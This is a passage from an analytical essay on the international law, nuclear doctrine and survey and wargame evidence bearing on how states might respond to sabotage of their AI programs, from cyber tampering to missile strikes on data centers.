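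Staying silent about an attack can also weaken a victim's legal position. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that allies may use force on a victim's behalf only if the victim has declared itself under attack and asked for help. The court also treated the American failure to report to the UN Security Council as a sign that the US government itself might not have believed it was acting in self-defense.

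### When sabotage counts as an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) sets out the main exception, Article 51, which recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs."

A state can be the victim of illegal force and still have no right to use force in return, because that right depends on an "armed attack." The International Court of Justice drew this distinction after Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting the contra rebels and mining its ports. The United States replied that it was defending El Salvador, where Nicaragua was allegedly arming the opposition. The court decided that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that gravity depends on "scale and effects." Sending armed bands across a border could qualify,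 but supplying weapons to rebels did not.

Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study by international lawyers, applies the scale-and-effects test to cyber operations. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence*, the operations that most clearly meet the test are those that kill or seriously injure a number of people, or that significantly damage or destroy property. Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* finds little sincere objection to treating physical damage by computer like physical damage by other means. The law is unsettled on operations that cause no physical damage. The National (2026) argues that financial loss, however large, cannot justify a military response, though France has said since 2019 that considerable economic damage might.

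This test gives little weight to lost time, which an AI power may mind more than a destroyed building.

The United States holds that any illegal use of force permits self-defense, a broad view that the Cyber Law Toolkit calls an outlier. Some governments also want to treat a campaign of small attacks, taken together, as one armed attack, but The National notes that no court has endorsed this.

### What a victim may do below that line

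A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's wrongful act. The injured state might suspend a treaty, or perhaps temporarily disrupt a computer network. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) exclude the threat or use of force from countermeasures. Otherwise, any breach of law, even of a trade agreement, could become an excuse for bombing, and the Charter's threshold for using force would mean very little.

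According to a United Nations commentary, the lawful purpose of countermeasures is to make the offending state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. This conflicts with a policy of deterrence by punishment. But the offender's obligations include repairing the damage, so a victim could continue its countermeasures until the saboteur paid for the lost chips. The measures would have to be proportionate to the injury and reversible where possible. If the victim took them against the wrong state, it would itself have broken the law.

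Countermeasures are also allowed only if the sabotage was unlawful, which is not always clear. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI by poisoning its training data. They think this would probably not count as force, and that a carefully designed operation might not count as unlawful intervention either, because intervention requires coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. If they are right, China could lawfully do the same to an American company. Other lawyers would call the intrusion a violation of sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

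A victim with no right to countermeasures can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats or restricting trade. The International Court of Justice did not regard the American embargo on Nicaragua, or a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota, as a breach of the rule against intervention. Economic threats face the fewest legal obstacles of any that a victim might make.

### How much force, and whether it could be nuclear

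A victim of an armed attack may use only as much force as defense requires. Australia's official position, reproduced by the Cyber Law Toolkit, is that the response must be necessary to repel an actual or imminent attack and proportionate in scope, scale and duration. Sabotage of an AI program may be over before anyone discovers it, so the victim would have to argue that more attacks were coming. A long investigation weakens that argument, so a government that waits for good evidence may lose the right to respond with force. One reason the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense in the Nicaragua case was that the United States had acted months after El Salvador repelled the rebels' main offensive.

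The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) summarizes the Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court found that proportionality does not rule out nuclear self-defense in every case, but that any nuclear use must also respect the laws of war, which forbid attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish them from military targets. The judges concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but they could not decide whether it would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence," in which a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven opponents had also voted against the finding that no comprehensive ban exists, so they presumably thought the conclusion too permissive.

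Losing an AI program would hardly threaten a nuclear power's survival immediately. It might later, if the saboteur went on to build superintelligence alone, but a victim would find it hard to argue that this prediction created a need for immediate defense.

Under the opinion, it is also illegal to threaten a use of force that would itself be illegal. A government that threatened a nuclear strike in response to a corrupted training run would probably break the law just by making the threat. A vague statement about responding to grave attacks would be much harder to challenge legally.

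### Three attacks under these rules

The first case is a saboteur that slips malicious code into a training run and destroys nothing except the value of the work. Most lawyers would find no armed attack, and even the American position would allow self-defence only if the tampering counted as force, which Corn and Jensen think unlikely. Hines, in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, finds no consensus on how the Charter applies to cyberattacks, least of all to ones without physical effects. The victim could restrict trade, and could take countermeasures if it could show that the intrusion was unlawful. The answer might change if the corrupted model later ran a power grid and caused deaths.

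If hackers took over a data center's power system and destroyed thousands of chips, the victim would have a much better claim, because the damage would be physical. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Cyber operation against the power grid* cautions that even a prohibited use of force permits self-defense only if it is grave enough. Destroying a few racks would probably fall short under the majority view, while destroying an entire site worth billions of dollars would probably qualify. Precedent is of limited help because, although many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. The victim may have more trouble proving that sabotage occurred at all, since the damage could look like an electrical fault.

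A missile strike that destroys a large data center is an armed attack on almost any reading of the law, and the victim could lawfully respond with force. Responsibility for a missile strike is also usually easier to prove, though not always. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. When Iran sued, the International Court of Justice (2003) found that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the missile, and that the evidence about a mine that had damaged an American warship was also inconclusive. The court also saw too little evidence of significant military activity on the platforms, which counted against the claim that attacking them was necessary.

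### Private laboratories and fearful saboteurs

Under the law, where a laboratory is matters more than who owns it. *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003* (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018) describes the Iranian oil platforms as commercial, although a state company ran them. The American strikes on them still counted as a use of force.

Ownership matters more when the data center is abroad. A Just Security article concludes that the 2026 Iranian strikes on Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began an armed conflict between Iran and those two countries. Amazon's being an American company does not by itself make the strikes an attack on the United States. The United States would have a firmer basis for using force if the host countries asked for its help.

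A saboteur would probably claim self-defense as well, and could argue that waiting for its rival to finish would be suicidal. In 1986 the International Court of Justice expressly took no view on self-defense against imminent attacks. Many governments accept such a right, but developing a dangerous technology is far from launching an attack. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, and the same reasoning would apply to an American program.

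A state has no right of self-defense against force that is itself lawful self-defense. If the saboteur were right that it acted in self-defense, military retaliation would be illegal. A saboteur that only corrupts some code may never have to make this argument, because it can deny having used force at all.

### How far the law has restrained retaliation

There is little sign that the law alone would stop a great power from carrying out a threat. The judgment against the American strikes on Iran's oil platforms came 16 years after the first strike, and the United States did not take part in the main phase of the Nicaragua case. A leader deciding whether to strike a nuclear-armed saboteur would worry far more about its response than about a court ruling.

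Legal doubts could still make retaliation slower or milder. Government lawyers review military plans, and allies may refuse the use of their bases or decline to join sanctions if the evidence looks weak. The law may affect the saboteur's planning more, because it indicates roughly how much damage would justify a forceful response. Delaying a rival by months without destroying any hardware gives the victim the weakest legal case for using force, which is another reason for a careful saboteur to prefer tampering to missile strikes.

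## Does nuclear doctrine cover an attack on an AI program?

A saboteur trying to guess whether its attack could bring a nuclear response would start with declaratory policy, the statements nuclear powers publish about when they might use their weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. None of them has publicly said it would defend AI programs with nuclear weapons, but all except China have left themselves room to do so.

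### What the Pentagon wrote in 2018

Every American president from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden had the Pentagon set out nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. Wildeford and Delaney based their warning about nuclear war on the *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that the Office of the Secretary of Defense published during Donald Trump's first term. In it, the Pentagon wrote that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. These circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks."

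The Pentagon then gave examples of such attacks. They include attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command systems, or the systems that detect and assess an incoming attack. The words "include, but are not limited to" introduce the list, so an attack on a target it doesn't mention may still qualify.

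This commitment is much weaker than it may seem. To qualify, an attack must be strategic, significant and extreme, and the Pentagon defined none of these words. Even then, the president would only consider a nuclear response. The Pentagon was more definite elsewhere in the review, where it wrote that a terrorist nuclear attack "would qualify" as an extreme circumstance.

The review also gives different warnings about different attacks. It says that adversaries that escalate to nuclear weapons will suffer "unacceptable consequences," while the United States will "defeat" non-nuclear strategic attacks. But a state could hardly defeat the sabotage of a training run if investigators discovered it a month later. A broader passage warns that non-nuclear aggression would also carry a risk of intolerable consequences. The Pentagon also wanted adversaries to believe that the United States could identify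 whoever was behind "new forms of aggression," but identifying who sabotaged an AI model would be very hard.

The vagueness is deliberate. The Pentagon declined to promise that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, and wrote that it would keep "some ambiguity" about what might bring a nuclear response. With a precise list, rivals would know which attacks would not bring one. But Schelling's objection to the threat "I may retaliate" applies here too.

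In the review, the United States also promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the NPT and keep its rules. The Pentagon reserved the right to adjust this promise as technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack develop and spread. Neither the promise nor the reservation matters much for AI sabotage, because the most likely saboteurs, China and Russia, have nuclear weapons and were never covered. The promise might protect a non-nuclear state whose territory or networks the saboteur had used.

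### Did this change American policy?

Critics said in 2018 that the Pentagon had widened the role of nuclear weapons, and officials replied that it had only clarified existing policy. Barack Obama's 2010 review had called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the arsenal, but it also allowed for a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack by a nuclear power or by a state in breach of the NPT. So even under Obama, China could not have ruled out a nuclear response to a missile attack on American data centers.

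The 2010 review also reserved the right to change its assurance, but only if biological weapons became more dangerous. In 2018 the Pentagon kept much of that wording but replaced the reference to biological weapons with one to non-nuclear strategic attack technologies in general.

Cyberattacks caused the most controversy. A draft that leaked in January 2018 linked non-nuclear strategic attacks to cyberspace in a passage about nuclear command systems, and newspapers reported that the United States might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The published version dropped that wording, and its declaratory passage does not mention cyberattacks. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, denied that the Pentagon wanted new low-yield nuclear weapons to respond to cyberattacks. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in the review's preface that the new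 approach "in no way" lowered the nuclear threshold, because adversaries would see that even limited nuclear use would bring them unacceptable consequences.

Mattis was arguing about an enemy's decision to use nuclear weapons, and barely addressed whether the United States had become more willing to use them first. Selva's denial also covers less than it seems to. The review proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new nuclear cruise missile for ships. One stated purpose of these weapons was to provide credible responses to non-nuclear strategic attacks as well as nuclear ones.

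The officials were right that the United States had never promised to use nuclear weapons only against nuclear attacks. But a saboteur comparing the two texts would have reason to see more risk in the later one, because it named infrastructure as a target whose loss might justify a nuclear response. Dropping the word "cyber" gave a saboteur little reassurance, because the Pentagon described the attacks by what they hit, not by the weapon used.

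### From the 2022 review to the 2026 strategy

Biden promised in the 2020 campaign to declare that the US nuclear arsenal's sole purpose was to deter or answer nuclear attacks. In October 2022 his Pentagon decided against this. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the United States would keep "a very high bar for nuclear employment" without ruling out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear strategic threat to the homeland, forces abroad or allies. The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats* quotes the new wording, under which nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks." The 2010 and 2018 reviews had left the same possibility open, so the headline is wrong to call this a change.

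The 2022 phrase describes an attack by its consequences, which would help a victim argue that an intrusion qualified, even if it killed no one, because it had set back the victim's progress in a vital technology by a year. The words "narrow range" and "very high bar" weaken that argument. The Pentagon also kept a sole-purpose declaration as a long-term goal.

The second Trump administration preferred the older text. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good." The same month, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that the arsenal must help to deter "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks on the American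 homeland." In the testimony, reproduced by NIPP (2026), he also described nuclear weapons as a backstop to a strategy of denial and not a substitute for one. For AI, that strategy would mean protecting the data centers before relying on nuclear threats.

The Pentagon began a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a posture review. An August NBC News report, the opening of which appears in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), cites five people familiar with the plans and describes the new strategy as classified and focused on the possible use of shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia. Colby said that month that the Pentagon would not release the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). It had not appeared by early December. However, the executive branch must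 send Congress a summary of any changes to the president's guidance on using nuclear weapons 60 days before they take effect.

So nobody outside government can check what the strategy says about non-nuclear attacks. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said declaratory policy would stay the same. It is a little unclear which policy they meant, since the latest formal statement is Biden's but Colby praised Trump's. Liang reads both as allowing the United States, in extreme circumstances, to use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. They differ in how much reason they give a rival to think that an attack on a data center might qualify.

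### Colby's case for limited options

In a speech published as *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby said the defining military problem of the era was how to defend interests that are important but "not existential" against major powers with nuclear weapons. A leading AI program fits that description well, at least until someone is close to superintelligence, so his argument may apply to AI sabotage more directly than the classified text does.

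Colby thinks that a president who can choose only between conventional force and a massive nuclear strike will probably refuse the strike, because its consequences would be out of proportion to what the two sides were fighting about. Rivals know this, so the threat does not deter them. Colby's *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, made an early version of this case and argued for low-yield weapons that could help defeat a Russian or Chinese attack on American allies without starting an all-out nuclear war. In August 2026 Colby asked for "credible, rational nuclear options" and a strategy tied to the interest at stake, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026).

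In the invented example used earlier, retaliation was worth 50 units to the victim of sabotage, while a large nuclear exchange threatened an expected loss of 9,000. Suppose the victim instead launched a single low-yield strike, with an even chance of a similar strike in return that would lose it 1,000 units. Suppose there were also a 1% chance of the exchange growing into a large nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000. The victim's expected loss would be 500 plus 100, or 600 units. The threat would be far closer to worth carrying out, but the expected loss would still be 12 times the gain. For the strike to make sense, the victim would have to value retaliation at more than 600 units, perhaps because it expected further attacks on everything it rebuilt.

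Colby's plans are also for a different kind of conflict. Officials' examples are regional wars, in which nuclear weapons might stop an invading army. Liang notes that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and on China's defense industry. Such strikes might stop an invasion of Taiwan, but they wouldn't restore a ruined model. Correll describes a broader range of options, from secret non-kinetic tools through conventional force to a limited nuclear exchange, and sabotage would presumably call for a response near the non-kinetic end.

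Some supporters of a larger arsenal disagree with Colby and think that threats of limited use are believable only if the United States would also win at the next level of escalation, so that the enemy dares not reply. NBC reported that the review would put less weight on "damage limitation," the ability to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the focus on regional weapons suggests the United States will not try, at least in the short term, to keep that ability against Russia and China at once. If so, a saboteur with a large arsenal could be fairly confident that it could hit back.

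Arms control advocates welcome less emphasis on damage limitation but oppose the rest. Kimball and Liang argue in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that nobody can guarantee that a nuclear exchange would stay limited. On November 24, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the Pentagon to drop the plans. Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (2026) quotes them calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction." There may not be many new weapons soon. Kadlec told Congress that work on additional regional options would rely on the existing stockpile and platforms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*.

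### Russia, China, Britain and France

The victim might not be the United States. Russia's 2020 principles allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or to conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state. In November 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a new version that lowered the threshold for conventional aggression to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. In *Пентагон готовит новую ядерную стратегию против России и Китая*, an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, Belkin (2026) notes that Russia has also begun treating an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power takes part in or supports it.

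A cyberattack on a Russian AI laboratory would not easily count as aggression with conventional weapons, and losing the laboratory would hardly threaten Russia's territory. A clause in both versions of the doctrine fits better. It covers enemy action against critical state or military facilities if disabling them would disrupt a nuclear response, without specifying the kind of action. A missile attack on the laboratory might also fall under a clause added in 2024, which applies when there is reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing the Russian border.

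American commanders think Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use in more situations than its wording suggests. In testimony reproduced by NIPP, Correll described it as allowing nuclear use to prevent defeat in a regional war or to force an end to a conflict on acceptable terms. Neither purpose has much to do with peacetime sabotage.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to any non-nuclear attack on a Chinese AI program, however destructive. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military suggest that, despite the promise, Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command systems, or that had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. Even if the Pentagon is right,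 China could not openly threaten nuclear retaliation for sabotage without giving up its pledge.

Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence," including the defense of its NATO allies, and it is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use them. Like the United States, it assures non-nuclear members of the NPT that it will not attack them with nuclear weapons. In 2021 it reserved the right to reconsider this assurance if emerging technologies had an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. That reservation concerns technologies an enemy might use against Britain, so it would cover an attack carried out with AI more naturally than an attack on AI.

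France's policy is the most broadly worded. Its nuclear weapons protect its "vital interests" against any form of aggression by another state, and French presidents avoid saying exactly what those interests are. France also reserves the option of a single nuclear warning strike to show an aggressor that the nature of the conflict has changed. A French president could therefore declare an AI program vital without contradicting any published text, but a saboteur would not know in advance whether the president would do so.

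### Would a commercial data center count as infrastructure?

On an ordinary reading, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review's reference to attacks on "infrastructure" would cover an attack on an AI program. The Pentagon did not define the word, and elsewhere in the document it uses "infrastructure" for the laboratories and factories that make nuclear weapons. But the passage on when the United States might use nuclear weapons lists infrastructure alongside the civilian population, which suggests a broader meaning. Private ownership doesn't seem to matter, since private companies also own most American power lines and telephone networks.

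Other official lists offer some support. The US government recognizes 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, communications and information technology, though data centers have no sector of their own. Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024. But governments use these lists to organize protection and emergency help, and the lists are far too broad to mark nuclear red lines. The US commercial facilities sector, for example, includes hotels, casinos and stadiums.

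The 2018 wording is just as broad. It covers the infrastructure of partners as well as allies, so it arguably covered the Amazon sites in the Gulf that Iranian drones damaged in March 2026. The United States was already at war with Iran and did not respond with nuclear weapons. Whether a target counts as infrastructure therefore matters much less than whether the attack was significant enough to be extreme.

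This may leave the most valuable AI sites less protected. A cloud data center may handle payments, hospital records and government services, so its loss would quickly hurt many people. A site used only to train the next model may serve no outside customers. A saboteur could disable the training site without interrupting public services, which would greatly damage the victim's position in AI but look very little like an attack on civilian infrastructure.

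### Could losing the program be an extreme circumstance if nobody died?

The 2018 text covers some attacks that kill nobody, such as disabling an unmanned warning satellite. It lists attacks on warning and command systems because they could leave a country unable to detect or answer a nuclear strike. Losing an AI program usually has no such immediate effect.

A victim could reply that the danger is only delayed, citing the disarming threat that Pimpale describes. The text does not exclude this argument, but the argument depends on a forecast, as it does under the law of self-defense. A government that called this an extreme circumstance would struggle to explain why it had not said the same about a rival's lead in missiles or submarines.

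The scale of the attack probably matters more. Corrupting one training run is very hard to fit into the 2018 wording and harder still to fit into the 2022 version. Destroying a single large site could qualify on paper, though whether it was "significant" would be open to dispute. A missile attack on dozens of data centers across the United States would easily qualify, but so would one on dozens of car factories, because the doctrine covers large attacks on the homeland in general.

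### What if the program supports nuclear command?

Nuclear doctrine is most likely to cover an attack on an AI program if the program is tied to nuclear command. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review lists attacks on nuclear command, warning and attack-assessment systems among those that could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response, and Russia's principles contain a similar clause. Colby and Correll have given no sign that the 2026 strategy changes this.

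In the 2018 review, the Pentagon described the American command system as a set of satellites, radars, aircraft, ground stations, command posts and control centers. Its five functions were detecting and assessing attacks, planning, holding conferences among decision-makers, receiving the president's orders, and directing the forces. The Pentagon did not list commercial data centers among the system's parts, but it also planned to improve "decision support technology." A model that helped officers judge whether a radar signal was a missile would be performing the first function, detecting and assessing attacks. Disabling the computers that ran it could then count as an attack on the warning system, even if they were in a commercial building.

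Supplying a model to the military once would not be enough. If the armed forces run their own copy on protected computers, an attack on the company's training site would not affect that copy. A saboteur who corrupted the model before delivery might do more harm to nuclear command than one who burned down the training site.

A saboteur may not know what each data center's computers are used for. A government could exploit this by announcing that some of its AI data centers support nuclear warning, without naming them, so that attacking any of them would carry some nuclear risk. But the announcement would also give rivals a reason to treat those data centers as military targets in a war. And if one of them failed during a crisis, officers would have to decide quickly whether the cause was a faulty cooling system or the start of a nuclear attack.

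## Would a leader really use nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so there is no record of leaders carrying out threats like the one in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Researchers have instead questioned voters and officials, run war games, and studied cases in which a nuclear power was attacked and did not use its nuclear weapons. None of this work involved an attack on an AI program.

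### What Americans would support

In a study published in full in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack by its means or by its damage. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labor market and had each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure, with varying levels of damage. They reported in Good Authority that when the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear attack.

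The researchers concluded that Americans would find nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive, although these figures are for airstrikes. They suggested that the gap may exist because people can't imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, the culprit is harder to identify, the deaths come days later, and there are no bombs to fear. A sabotaged training run would probably provoke even less anger, because it kills nobody.

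Other experiments give more weight to damage. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack in kind but will escalate as deaths and economic losses mount. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American deaths sharply raise support for airstrikes. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that covertness matters more than either the means of attack or the damage, because support for retaliation depends on the certainty and timing of attribution. Sabotage might cost an AI company billions of dollars, but if nobody died and the culprit was uncertain, the public would have little reason to demand a war.

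*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and became much more willing to use them when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying critical targets. Those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States. Many scholars had expected less support, and some had argued that a "nuclear taboo" made using nuclear weapons unthinkable whatever the military benefit.

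Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found a stronger dislike of nuclear weapons themselves. They showed 1,046 Americans hypothetical military strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected deaths mattered most, but when deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents still liked cyberattacks best and nuclear weapons least.

The most detailed recent experiment, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that the United States would win anyway and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. When the ground war would kill 40,000 Americans, 50% chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. In a version closer to AI sabotage, which gave no figure for American deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition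 at home, 13.8% chose the same strike.

Adding a less destructive option also increased support for a nuclear strike. Among respondents who first saw only a strike that would kill two million people, 27.6% supported it. When they could also choose a strike that would kill 100,000, support for some kind of nuclear strike rose to 40%. This slightly supports Colby's view that a president who has options for limited nuclear strikes is more likely to use them. Another group of researchers tested tailored nuclear weapons in both a survey and a wargame. The survey suggested that such weapons made escalation more likely, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

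The imaginary Iran also had no nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, but none of the targets in those experiments could have retaliated with nuclear weapons either. China and Russia are likely saboteurs and could retaliate that way, so these figures probably overstate support for using nuclear weapons against them.

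### Fictional cabinets in a nuclear crisis

Wargame players have more time to think about the enemy's response, and they have to agree on a plan with others. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, run in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power facing a neighbor of equal strength. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded, and intelligence suggested it might use nuclear weapons first.

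The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit," a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command network. Other teams learned that the enemy had the same kind of access to their network. The rest were in both situations or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
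| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, after an invasion far more threatening than the loss of some data centers. Every team that used them had an exploit. Many players whose own command network was vulnerable said this made them more careful, often because they doubted their weapons would work. If real leaders react the same way, a victim that fears for its nuclear command may become more cautious, and an overconfident attacker may be the greater danger.

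Some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated it, so that the enemy could not prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership. One team ordered its commanders to launch if the enemy successfully attacked the command network, even if the attack was non-nuclear, and planned to tell the enemy about the order. This could make the threat believable without relying on a leader's willingness to order a launch, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

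The differences between the groups rest on a small number of teams. The 115 teams were split four ways, so 21% of one group is probably about six teams. The game also had no live opponent, so no team had to deal with an unexpected reply.

People show more restraint in wargames and surveys that involve only cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider note that American decision-makers in crisis wargames were more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to respond with military force. In a survey of 800 people described by The Monkey Cage (2018), about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic response, and 18% wanted to escalate with offensive cyber operations.

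### From respondents to presidents

Surveys of the public are better evidence of the political pressure on a leader than of what the leader would do. A respondent can choose a nuclear strike in a few seconds and without consequences, while a president would have advisers, secret intelligence and perhaps a family in a target city. In *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) found that British parliamentarians and ordinary citizens differed substantially in their support for such strikes.

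Public opinion may still affect officials' advice. In another experiment, British members of parliament and American and British government employees imagined advising their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 civilians. Half read that 81% of the public supported nuclear retaliation, and the other half read that 81% opposed it. Those who read of public support were significantly more willing to recommend a nuclear strike. When the imaginary attack was a North Korean nuclear strike, public opinion clearly influenced only the British government employees.

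The same participants found an Indian threat to retaliate against Pakistan with nuclear weapons more credible if they read that the Indian public supported nuclear use. So a saboteur might look at opinion polls to judge whether its victim was bluffing. If the cyberattack killed nobody, the polls would probably show little support for nuclear retaliation, which would encourage the saboteur.

But averages are a poor guide to what one leader would do, and in the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, people with the most punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people with the least punitive attitudes. And the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has experience of cyber operations during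 a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals, so the players and respondents had to imagine a situation that no leader has faced.

### The threat to Iraq in 1991

The best-known American attempt to deter a non-nuclear attack with a vague nuclear threat came just before the Gulf War. On January 9, 1991, Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. In the letter, Bush warned that "you and your country will pay a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorist attacks on members of the coalition. He didn't mention nuclear weapons. Baker added that the American people would demand vengeance and that "we have the means to exact it."

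James Baker, the US secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that an Iraqi chemical attack might bring nuclear retaliation, although President George H. W. Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons in response.

Iraq had chemical weapons and did not use them in the war. In 1995 Aziz told Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN weapons inspectors, that Iraq had understood the warning as a nuclear threat and held back because of it. If this is true, a threat that the president never meant to carry out prevented a chemical attack.

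There are good reasons to doubt that fear of nuclear retaliation kept Saddam from using chemical weapons. Aziz may have preferred to say that Iraq had yielded to a nuclear superpower. Bush and Baker had also hinted that they would overthrow the regime, which may have frightened Saddam more. Scott Sagan, who co-wrote *Atomic Aversion*, and Benjamin Buch studied captured Iraqi recordings and argued that Saddam saw his chemical weapons as a last resort.

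The coalition never marched on Baghdad, so Iraq may never have needed a last resort. Iraqi troops also set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, which Bush's letter had forbidden in the same passage, and the United States did not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Even if the bluff worked on Iraq, a saboteur such as China or Russia would be harder to frighten. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and it was about to fight a coalition that could have removed its government by conventional means. China and Russia have also had decades to learn from Baker's memoirs that the threat was a bluff.

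### The commitment trap

Sagan drew a different lesson from 1991. In a 2000 article he argued that a vague nuclear threat can create a commitment where none existed. If the threat fails, a president may feel forced to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for keeping promises, which Sagan called the commitment trap. This pressure makes the threat more believable, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if the threat fails.

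The invented numbers used earlier give an idea of how strong the trap would have to be. Retaliation was worth 50 units to the victim, while the expected loss was 9,000 from a large nuclear strike and 600 from a limited one. If backing down after a threat costs the leader a further $K$, retaliation makes sense only if

$$50 + K > q \times L$$

where $q \times L$ is the expected loss. $K$ would have to exceed 8,950 for the large strike, but only 550 for the limited one. A leader is therefore more likely to fall into the trap if limited weapons are available.

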